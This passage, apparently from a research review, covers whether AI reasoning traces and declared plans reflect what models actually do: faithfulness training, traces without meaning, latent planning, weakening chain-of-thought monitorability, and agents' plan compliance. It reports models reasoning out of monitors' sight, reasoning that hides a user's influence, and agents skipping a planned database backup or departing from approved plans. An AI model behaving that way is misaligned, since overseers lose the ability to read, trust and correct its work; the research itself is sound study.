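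These results make it unlikely that the models in most edit tests detected the edits and followed them anyway. But a model could still give less weight to an unusual sentence without being able to report that anything is wrong, which would fit the weak effect of handwritten sentences. Newer closed models might also be better at detecting edits, but outside researchers can't test this because they can't insert edited text into those models' reasoning.

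### Training reasoning to predict behavior

Training may be able to make reasoning text more informative. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets a second language model, which they call the simulator, predict what the first would do on a related question.

In the main version, the two related questions are identical except that one includes a cue, such as the user's opinion. The simulator reads the model's reasoning and answer for the question with the cue, then predicts the model's answer to the question without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it. Training makes the successful rewrites more likely and the misleading originals less likely.

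In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. GPT-OSS 120B agreed with her both before and after training. Before training, its reasoning mentioned her opinion but gave no sign that the opinion had affected the answer. After training, the model first explained in its reasoning why eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match her view.

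Hase and Potts scored the simulator by

√(recall × (1 − false positive rate)),

where recall is the share of real influences it detects, and the false positive rate is how often it reports an influence that isn't there. Across four sets of questions, GPT-OSS 120B's score rose by 31 to 48 points. On one set, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false positives stayed below 3%. Asking a model to be faithful, or to reason for longer, helped much less.

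The gains were smaller for other kinds of related questions, such as the same question about a different substance. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four sets it rose because the model's answers became more predictable rather than because its reasoning became more informative. Training also had little effect for cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. In a test with Qwen3-235B, the score for these cues rose from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favor of an option rose from 34% to 72%.

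This training makes the reasoning describe more accurately what influenced the answer, which could help an operator see where to intervene. It doesn't aim to make the answer change when someone edits the reasoning. If someone deleted the sentence about adjusting to the user's view, the model might still agree with her, because her opinion would remain in the prompt. Removing her opinion from the prompt would be a more direct correction, and the operator would at least know from the trained reasoning that the opinion mattered.

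## Training on wrong reasoning, and planning inside the network

Hase and Potts used training to make reasoning text more informative. Other researchers have trained models on deliberately wrong reasoning paired with correct answers. If those models still learn to solve problems, writing the text can help them for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

Training on nonsense shows what a model can learn to do without meaningful text. A model trained on sound reasoning might still depend on that reasoning and follow an edited step. Editing the steps tests whether it does.

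### Search records for mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They chose mazes because software can check every step of the reasoning, which is nearly impossible with pages of prose. Before each path, the model writes a record, called a trace, of a search by the standard path-finding algorithm A*.

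A* keeps an open list of cells to explore and a closed list of cells it has finished with. It always takes the open cell with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to cell n, and h(n) is the number of rows and columns between n and the goal, ignoring walls. A cell 5 steps from the start, with the goal 3 columns and 4 rows away, scores 5 + 7 = 12. The trace has one line for each cell that A* adds to the open list and one for each cell it closes, with the cell's coordinates and both costs.

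The checking software replays the trace line by line. It rejects the whole trace if any line enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. The trace must also reach the goal and imply the path the model gives as its answer.

The main experiment used three versions of the same 500,000 training mazes, all with correct paths. One version had no traces, one had correct traces, and one gave each maze the trace from a different maze. These are the percentages of new mazes that each model solved:

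| Traces in training | Mazes like those in training | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| From other mazes | 83.3 | 11.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but it solved slightly more mazes than the model trained on correct traces. Its lead was much larger when the training mazes had randomly placed walls (89.1% to 56.2%).

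A likely explanation is that the extra tokens let the network do more computation. While it writes lines about some other maze, it can work on the real one in its internal states, and later tokens can use those states through attention. Such a trace would work much like the vectors in *CALR*. Although it looks just like a search, editing it would probably have no effect.

In a smaller experiment that mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy fell when a few of the traces were swapped and recovered when nearly all were. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness.

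The model trained on correct traces is closer to what an operator would want. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. In a separate test of longer searches, that share was 87.9% for lengths seen in training and 51.8% for the longest searches.

Nearly all of the model's lines are valid even when only 51.8% of its traces pass. Each line takes about five tokens, so the longest traces have over 800 lines, and one bad line is enough to fail a trace. If errors were independent, a 51.8% pass rate would mean roughly one bad line in 1,300, compared with one in 3,500 at familiar lengths. The model does make more errors per line on longer searches.

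Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths, sometimes weakened the link between trace and answer. For the model trained on correct traces from mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on corridor mazes, however, that share stayed near 98% on familiar mazes.

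Trace length can also mislead readers. On familiar mazes, the model wrote longer traces when A* needed more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On unfamiliar mazes with random walls, the correlation was 0.02, so a reader who took a long trace as a sign of a hard problem would often be wrong.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that reasoning text doesn't need an interpretable meaning to be useful. Their experiments support that claim well for small models and mazes, but are weaker evidence about models that learned from human writing, where the words already had meanings before any training on reasoning.

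### Correct answers with invalid traces

In September 2026, a related study found that meaning mattered more. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems in the style of grade-school math. (Kambhampati is an author of this study, the maze study and the question-answering study below, so they aren't fully independent.)

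In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. Arithmetic wraps around at 23 to keep numbers small, so 21 + 18 gives 16. The steps in a valid trace are 21 manatees per marsh, 21 salivary glands per manatee, 16 organs per manatee and finally 21 × 16, which wraps around to 14 organs per marsh.

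The generator knows exactly which quantities each step needs, so software can check four things:

- Each quantity a step uses has an earlier definition.
- Each step uses the right quantities.
- The arithmetic is correct.
- The trace ends with the quantity in the question.

The second check can fail even when the numbers are correct. To find the organs per manatee, the model should add the salivary glands to the ilea. If it adds the number of manatees in the marsh instead, it still gets 16, because both quantities happen to be 21. This reasoning would give the wrong answer if the two quantities differed.

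The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations and tested on problems with up to 23. On the hardest problems, the model trained on valid traces answered 2,376 of 4,096 correctly, but 750 of those answers (31.6%) had invalid traces. At 15 operations, only 0.5% of correct answers did. Longer traces can't explain most of this increase, because a constant error rate per step would have raised the share to less than 1%.

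None of the 750 invalid traces failed because of arithmetic. Just over half were also well formed and failed only when the software compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantities. An operator who read such a trace without checking it against the question would have no reason to object to it.

Puduppully and colleagues also damaged the training traces in several ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where always answering zero would score about 15%:

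| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

Here, swapped traces were slightly worse than no traces at all. The 81.7% comes mainly from short problems, and on the hardest ones the model did little better than always answering zero. The form of the answer may be one reason this result differs from the mazes. A path is a long list of moves, so a model can do some of the work while writing it, whereas the answer to a word problem is a single number, and the model has to do a long chain of calculations before writing it. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that long serial calculations have to pass through the text.

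Scrambled traces kept much of their value even though nobody could read the scrambled part. It still contained the names and numbers in random order, and the model could apparently use them. A trace can therefore contain information the model needs in a form an operator can't sensibly edit.

Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on iGSM calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as evidence that the models plan. Puduppully and colleagues also tested this inference, by keeping the text of each problem but asking about a different quantity. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant facts. Nearly all the extra steps would have helped answer the original question. The models had partly learned to work toward the quantity that training questions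 always asked for, which looks like planning as long as the questions stay the same.

Puduppully and colleagues note that an invalid trace doesn't show that the network did no useful reasoning internally, and that they didn't measure whether answers depend causally on the traces. They also warn against applying numbers from small models to the leading ones. The 31.6% figure does show that, on problems harder than those in training, a correct answer is poor evidence that the reasoning above it is valid.

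### Traces that help models and traces that people like

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) studied wrong traces in models that had already learned ordinary language and asked people to rate the traces. They describe overlapping parts of this work in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* and *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, which report the same ratings.

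One question lists jobs and asks where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A correct trace gives the relation between the dates ("during") and the relevant fact, a job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace gives the wrong relation and the wrong fact, but the right answer still follows it. One model trained on incorrect traces cited a job in 1959 and then correctly answered with the museum.

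These are the percentages of correct answers on three sets of questions:

| Model and questions | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, overlapping dates | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, overlapping dates | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, overlapping dates | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, web searches | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, web searches | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
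| Qwen3-1.7B, simple stories | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, simple stories | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, and training without traces was best in three. Correct traces aren't necessary for good answers on these questions, but the results don't show that incorrect traces work better.

For the ratings, Bhambri and colleagues compared four kinds of trace on the questions about dates: DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, summaries of it, explanations of it, and the short rule-based traces described above. Training on R1's reasoning produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models, all except Qwen3-8B. The rule-based traces did worse than the other three kinds.

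They recruited 100 people, and each person saw only one kind of trace, with five questions. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rating | R1 reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand why the model concluded this | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

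People gave the lowest ratings to the traces that usually trained the best models. This doesn't prove that readability makes a trace less useful for training. R1's reasoning is much longer than the two sentences of rule-based text and contains far more of the work, and either difference could explain its advantage. The ratings also measure only how well people thought they understood the traces. Nobody had to find an error or predict what the model would do if a fact changed.

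One compromise is to let the model reason at length and show people a summary, which would probably be easier to read. But the answer comes from the long text, so people can't change the answer by editing the summary unless the software passes the edited version back to the model.

### Finding a rhyme before it appears

The evidence so far has been about text, but researchers can also look inside the network for plans it hasn't written. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test. Given the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night." Researchers can test whether anything in the network represents "night" before the second line begins.

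One method is probing. A transformer has an internal state h for each token at each layer. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, recorded these states for 1,000 couplets and trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict the rhyme word from the state at the line break. The probe calculates

softmax(Wh + b),

where W and b are numbers set by training and softmax turns the result into a probability for each possible word. If the probe does well on new couplets, the state must contain information about the coming rhyme.

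But the network might never use that information. The state at the line break depends on the words before it, including "fright", and that alone could let a probe predict a rhyme.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in a state. Researchers run the model on two versions of the first line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". They copy the state at the line break in one layer from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, then let the model continue. If the second line now ends in a word like "appear", the copied state must have influenced the rhyme. This is like an edit test, except that the experimenter changes numbers instead of words.

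Probing and patching gave different results. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that Ma and Rui tested, probes found more information about the rhyme at the line break than at the next word. However, patching the line break had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where it redirected 63% of rhymes at the most effective layer. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept referring back to the word "fright" itself as they wrote.

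In Gemma, the information moves from "fright" to the line break partway through the network. Up to about layer 30 of 62, changing the state at "fright" changes the rhyme. After that, the state at the line break matters more. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the true value could plausibly lie between 48% and 78%, but the contrast with the other models is large.

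### How far ahead models plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for latent planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The model must represent a future word, and that representation must cause it to write both the word and a context that suits the word. They call the first effect forward planning and the second backward planning.

Their simplest example requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an", because "accountant" follows. The smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" over 80% of the time.

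To find out why, they used transcoders, additional networks that break part of a model's calculation into many features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and each tends to respond to one concept. A feature for "accountant" was active before the model wrote "an". Turning off features like this one made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely in cases where the model had failed. Amplifying randomly chosen features didn't help.

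The same models planned much less when writing couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for one rhyme and strengthened those for another, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme, about 40% of the time for the 14B model. To test for backward planning, where a model chooses earlier words to fit the planned ending, they removed the last word of each new line and checked whether the remaining words suited the new rhyme better than the original line did. The remaining words suited it no better, apart from occasional short phrases such as "in the night", so the models were aiming for a rhyme sound without shaping the rest of the line to fit it.

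Anthropic researchers had found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line, as Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) recount in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude ended the next line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" at the start of that line, Claude ended it with "a powerful habit" instead. Gemma-2-2B answered the same prompt with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no sign that it had chosen "habit" in advance.

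That small Gemma model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task, its code had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which requires the index 1 near the end of the line. A feature for "1" was already active several words earlier. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket too soon, and the program failed its test.

These results show that latent planning exists, so a written plan may not be the whole plan. But the hidden plans found so far are small, usually a word, a sound or a short phrase. None of these experiments found a hidden strategy lasting many steps, although methods designed to detect a particular future word would probably miss one. The models tested are also much smaller than today's leading systems, and planning increased with model size in the Qwen-3 tests.

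A latent plan doesn't necessarily prevent an edit from working. When an operator changes a step, the software recalculates the internal states from that point on, including any that depended on the old step. States from before the edit stay the same. Probes by Cox and colleagues suggest that the network sometimes determines its answer while reading the question, and editing the plan would leave the states that encode that answer unchanged.

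### Editing a description of the network's state

A model's internal states are lists of numbers that operators can't read, but researchers have started to translate them into text. A natural language autoencoder does this with two language models. One is trained to describe an internal state in words, and the other to rebuild the state from that description alone.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) used such a pair to change how Qwen3-1.7B reasons about math. At a paragraph break in the reasoning, the first model writes a description whose last paragraph predicts what comes next. Software replaces that prediction with one of two fixed texts. One predicts doubt, with a sentence like "Wait, let me double-check that," and the other predicts that the solution simply continues.

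The second model then rebuilds a state from each description, and the difference between the two states is

d = R(edited description) − R(original description),

where R is the rebuilding step. The software adds this difference to the real state h, scaled to a quarter of its length:

h′ = h + 0.25 ‖h‖ d/‖d‖.

The model continues from there, and Vitenko counted how often the next paragraph opened with an expression of doubt. There were 200 breaks before an ordinary paragraph and 200 before one that originally began with "Wait":

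| Original next paragraph | No change | Doubt edit | Continue edit | Random change of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.8% | 35.1% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Began with "Wait" | 96.5% | 96.7% | 74.2% | 94.1% |

Both edits worked in the intended direction, and the random changes had little effect. But the control was limited. Even with the doubt edit, nearly two-thirds of the ordinary paragraphs showed no doubt, and the edit changed a general tendency, not a particular step in a solution. The experiment also measured only expressed doubt, by looking for English words such as "Wait" and "But", so it would not count checking done without those words.

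For longer use, Vitenko averaged 35 continue edits from a single solution and added the result at every paragraph break after an initial delay. On the full GSM8K test, this shortened the text by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Asking the model to be concise shortened it by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy. On competition problems, the averaged edit lowered accuracy by 7 points, perhaps because it removed checks the model needed.

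Adding the averaged doubt edit throughout the reasoning did not clearly increase doubt, whereas reversing the averaged continue edit nearly doubled the number of doubtful paragraphs. An edit can therefore have its intended effect at one point but lose it when software turns it into a general rule.

It is also unclear how much the descriptions contributed. They sometimes included made-up details, such as a quotation that wasn't in the solution, and the rebuilt states captured only about 30% of the variation between states in reasoning text. Vitenko didn't test whether handwritten descriptions would work just as well. If they did, the method would still steer the model, but its success would be little evidence that the descriptions were accurate. Even so, the method lets people describe the change they want in words, which PILOT's hidden guidance does not.

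### Reasoning without writing it down

The newest models can do more without written steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

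In one of AISI's tests, models had to solve math problems without writing out any working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty and don't translate directly to other kinds of work.

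OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks at where this ability comes from. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that it improves with some changes to a network's architecture and with lower perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would score lower. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes models more capable, so models are likely to keep getting better at reasoning without writing out the steps, even if nobody aims for that.

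The same study measured what OpenAI calls chain-of-thought controllability, a model's ability to shape its own reasoning text on request, which is easy to confuse with an operator's control over the model. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had reported that this ability was low across leading models. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. A model with more of this ability might keep better to a plan's format, but the format would then be weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

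Both measures show what models can do, not what they usually do, and OpenAI describes them as imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without written steps may still depend on those steps when it writes them, but an operator can no longer assume that it needs them. The earlier models in AISI's test could not solve a problem that takes a strong student 20 minutes unless they wrote out their working, so part of the calculation had to happen in the text. GPT-6 Astra may be able to solve the same problem directly from the question, and correcting a step in its plan might then not change the answer.

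## Whether agents carry out the plans they are given or announce

The software running an agent logs every file the agent opens and every command it runs, so people can check whether it ran the tests, for example, without looking inside the network. It is harder to decide what the log should contain if the agent followed its plan.

An edited rubric implies one right score, but an agent's plan may turn out to be wrong because the agent writes it before seeing most of the relevant information. Suppose the agent with the calendar bug plans to correct the code that reads dates, then finds that this code works and the server's time zone is wrong. Following the plan would mean changing code that works. Most operators would want the agent to fix the time zone instead and tell them about the change of plan.

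In the earlier notation, the agent chooses its next action aₜ with probability p(aₜ | x, m, hₜ), where hₜ is the record of everything it has done and seen so far. The plan m stays the same length while hₜ grows, so after an hour the agent may have one page of plan and hundreds of pages of code and error messages. Something in hₜ can give the agent a good reason to depart from the plan, but a long hₜ can also make the plan easier to overlook, and in both cases the log shows a skipped step.

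### Measuring compliance in software repair

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 21,120 attempts by agents to fix reported bugs. They ran four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) in SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, change and run a project's code. SWE-agent's instructions contain the same plan for every bug: find the relevant code (navigation), write a test that reproduces the bug (reproduction), change the code (patch) and test the change (validation).

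Software assigned each action to a phase and calculated three scores:

- Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once in the log.
- Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the log together. It falls when the agent does other kinds of work.

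The overall score is their geometric mean,

(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

An agent that writes a test before reading any code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores 1, 3/4 and 1, which gives 0.91 overall. One that reads the code, patches it and submits scores 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which gives 0.63. An agent that completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests scores 1, 1 and 4/5, which gives 0.93, so the measure penalizes extra work even when it is useful. This is why Devstral's overall score was low even though it nearly always covered the four phases in order.

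The scores record the type of work but not its quality. An agent that opens the wrong file and writes a test unrelated to the bug can still score 1.

### Changing the plan

High compliance doesn't prove that the plan caused the agent's behavior. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral still usually went through the plan's four phases in order. GPT-5 mini followed much of the same sequence, often without reproduction, and the DeepSeek models mostly found the code and patched it. Devstral's log would therefore usually have matched the standard plan whether or not it had received one. Self-consistency has the same weakness with rubrics.

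Changing the plan gives better evidence. These are the results of the seven variations, compared with the standard plan:

| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| No plan | All four models fixed fewer bugs. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral and large for DeepSeek-R1. |
| Standard plan, repeated every five steps | All four models fixed more bugs. |
| No reproduction phase | GPT-5 mini and Devstral sometimes reproduced the bug anyway. Both fixed notably fewer bugs, as did DeepSeek-R1. |
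| No validation phase | GPT-5 mini did much worse and DeepSeek-V3 slightly worse. |
| Patch before reproduction | GPT-5 mini and Devstral fixed moderately fewer bugs. DeepSeek-V3 barely changed. |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | GPT-5 mini and Devstral, which often ran these tests already, changed little. DeepSeek-V3 did worse. |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Most models behaved much as before. |

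Moving the patch before reproduction is the closest of these to an edit test. On the bugs it fixed, Devstral's coverage was 0.99, but its order score was 0.75, exactly what an agent gets by keeping the old order, so the edit evidently failed. Liu and colleagues see this as agents preferring a workflow that works. They may be right that the old order is better, but an operator who had a reason to want the new order would not have got it.

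The other models' scores on this plan are harder to interpret. Under the published definitions, a new test counts as reproduction only if the agent writes it before changing the code, so an agent that followed the new order perfectly would seem to have skipped reproduction.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan does more harm than no plan. The results for GPT-5 mini and Devstral support this, since removing the whole plan hurt their performance only a little, while removing just the bug-reproduction phase hurt it much more. Without a plan, both models used their default approach and reproduced bugs more often than they did under the incomplete plan, so the incomplete plan did influence what they did.

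The results for DeepSeek-R1 are weaker evidence. Under the plan without reproduction, the model wrote tool requests in the wrong format on 349 of the 497 bugs in the main set, which led to repeated errors and often ended the run. Its success rate fell sharply, but much of that drop seems to reflect its failure to use the tools correctly, which is little evidence about its strategy for fixing bugs.

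All four models fixed more bugs with reminders, but compliance clearly rose only for DeepSeek-V3, so better compliance can't account for the whole gain. Liu and colleagues suggest that reminders may have stopped agents from wandering into unrelated parts of the project. Repeating the bug report every five steps might have had the same effect, but none of the eight settings tested that.

Compliance and success were also less closely related than the paper's summary implies. Successful runs had significantly higher compliance for Devstral and DeepSeek-R1, but not for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini, unsuccessful runs complied slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs, where the report already made the problem clear, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Liu and colleagues therefore advise against training agents to maximize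 compliance for its own sake.

### A worn-out benchmark

Of the 528 bugs in the study, 497 come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 problems from real software projects. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a page by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the set had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

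This mainly affects conclusions about success. A model that remembers a fix doesn't need to reproduce the bug or validate the patch, so the benchmark may understate how much those phases help on unfamiliar code. Remembered fixes also cast doubt on the cases where a model fixed a bug only without a plan. Each model had between 4 and 16 such cases after repeated runs to rule out luck. With the standard plan, the agent wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it went straight to a correct patch, which Liu and colleagues suspect it may have remembered.

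Tests that reject correct fixes are less of a problem when comparing plans, because the same tests apply to every plan. The compliance results are even more reliable, because remembering a particular fix can't explain why Devstral kept the old order. A workflow learned in training could explain it, but an operator would face that problem on new code too.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that models are less likely to have seen in training. Overall compliance was 13% lower on average. However, they started with 266 problems and kept only the 31 that at least one model had solved under the standard plan. That is a small sample, and choosing problems this way favors the standard plan in any comparison of success rates.

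### Plans that agents write themselves

Engineers wrote the plan in SWE-agent, but operators of coding assistants usually approve a plan that the agent has written for the task. Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested agent-written plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026). They used three newer models on web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), SWE-bench Verified and simulated household chores (ALFWorld).

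The agent first chose one of four planning modes and then wrote a plan:

- A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps.
- A sequential plan allows the agent to revise the remaining steps after each one.
- A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals with their own steps.
- A search plan lists several alternative approaches.

In one condition, the software simply added the plan to the agent's text and let it choose each action as usual. The table shows how often the agent then preserved the plan's structure, meaning that it carried out every checkable step in the order it had announced. Extra actions in between were allowed. The figures are percentages of runs:

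| Model | Mind2Web | WebArena | SWE-bench Verified | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 25.4 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 36.1 | 42.2 | 23.5 | 23.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 28.2 | 61.4 | 12.1 | 21.5 |

Agents preserved longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 preserved 39% of plans with four or five steps but only 10% of those with eight to ten. A similar drop could occur even if the agent were as reliable on each step of a long plan as on each step of a short one. With an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step, it would complete a four-step plan 41% of the time and a nine-step plan 13% of the time.

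The measure is also rough. The checking software matches the wording of each step to the agent's actions, and Oota and colleagues compared its results with the judgments of two people on 100 household runs. Even with the whole log available, the two people agreed on whether the agent had followed its plan in only 71% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35 between the two people, and 0.31 and 0.34 between the software and each of them.

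Another problem is that the check uses the agent's original plan. The sequential mode exists to let the agent revise its plan, but an agent that dropped a step while revising would count as having broken the structure.

### Structure, steps and success

In another condition, software managed the plan. It sent the agent one step at a time, for example, or handed each subgoal to a separate worker. Oota and colleagues count the structure as preserved by design, so they measured how many of the steps the agent completed. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4, with every task run in each mode:

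| Tasks and planning mode | Steps planned | Steps completed | Runs that completed the whole plan | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, predefined | 4.6 | 56% | 9% | 4.8% |
| Mind2Web, sequential | 4.4 | 80% | 40% | 5.3% |
| Mind2Web, hierarchical | 4.8 | 54% | 1% | 4.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, predefined | 4.8 | 30% | 1% | 37.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, sequential | 3.8 | 100% | 100% | 39.5% |
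| SWE-bench Verified, hierarchical | 13.7 | 16% | 0.5% | 44.2% |

On the software tasks, the hierarchical mode completed the smallest share of its steps but solved the most problems. Its plans were long and each run was limited to 24 actions, so the agent may have run out of actions or fixed the bug before reaching the later steps. The sequential mode's 100% completion rate is probably less impressive than it looks, because an agent that can revise its remaining steps can also change the plan to match what it has done.

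In the first condition too, runs sometimes succeeded without keeping to the plan or failed despite keeping to it. DeepSeek-V4 solved 36.0% of the software problems but preserved the plan's structure in only 25.4% of runs, so more than a quarter of its successful runs must have departed from the plan, even if every run that kept to it succeeded. On Mind2Web, it preserved the structure in 44.6% of runs but solved only 3.8% of the tasks, so at least nine in ten of the runs that kept to the plan failed.

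Just adding the agent's own plan to its text made little difference to its success rate. On the software problems, DeepSeek-V4 solved 38.4% without a plan and 36.0% with one. The rate rose to 44.2% when software managed a hierarchical plan, though Oota and colleagues got 41.0% without a plan by running the agent three times and having a language model pick the best attempt.

An operator who reads a plan before approving it may not be able to tell from its quality whether the agent will succeed. On the household tasks, another language model scored each plan from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next, and the correlation between this score and success was never higher than 0.18. Most of the average scores were above 2.4, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely. Still, the result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible explanations.

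### Completing eight steps out of ten

Suppose an operator approves a ten-step plan for the calendar bug, and two agents each complete eight of the steps:

| Step | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the error | Done | Done |
| 2. Find the code that reads dates | Done | Done |
| 3. Check how the database stores dates | Done | Done |
| 4. Write a test for the bug | Done | Done |
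| 5. Back up the database | Skipped | Skipped |
| 6. Convert the stored dates to the new format | Done | Skipped |
| 7. Correct the code | Done | Done |
| 8. Run the new test | Done | Done |
| 9. Test the three other programs | Done | Done |
| 10. Write a summary | Skipped | Done |

Adherence is the number of completed steps divided by the number of planned steps, so both agents score 80%. The first agent skipped the backup, which may have been the only step the operator cared about, and changed every appointment in the database. The second found at step 3 that the dates were already in the new format, so it skipped the unnecessary backup and conversion and explained why in its summary.

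Weighting the steps helps only partly. If the backup counts for 11 points and every other step for 1, both agents fall to 8 out of 20, or 40%. A reader can tell from the score that something important is missing, but not that the second agent had a good reason.

The second agent's score would depend on each study's rules. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which introduced a widely reused rubric for judging agents, counts skipping a planned step as a failure regardless of its effect on the result. Oota and colleagues adapted this rubric and told their judge not to penalize an agent that explicitly revises its plan for a valid reason. The second agent would do well under that rule but would still fail their check of structure. The two agents would get nearly the same phase scores for software repair, since both found the code, reproduced the bug, patched it and tested the patch.

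Steps like the backup may also be the ones agents are most likely to skip, because the next step can run without them. An agent can't patch code it hasn't found, but it can convert a database without backing it up. In the software-repair study, agents tended to skip reproduction and validation, the phases that check the work. If omissions cluster in this way, a figure of 80% adherence overstates how often agents carry out the safeguards a cautious operator cares about. A more useful report would list the skipped steps with the agent's reason for each.

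### What approval commits an agent to

Coding assistants restrict an agent most strictly before the user approves its plan. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a planning agent that has no tools for changing files, so it can't begin the work early. The user can approve the plan or send it back with comments. After approval, the main agent continues with access to every tool.

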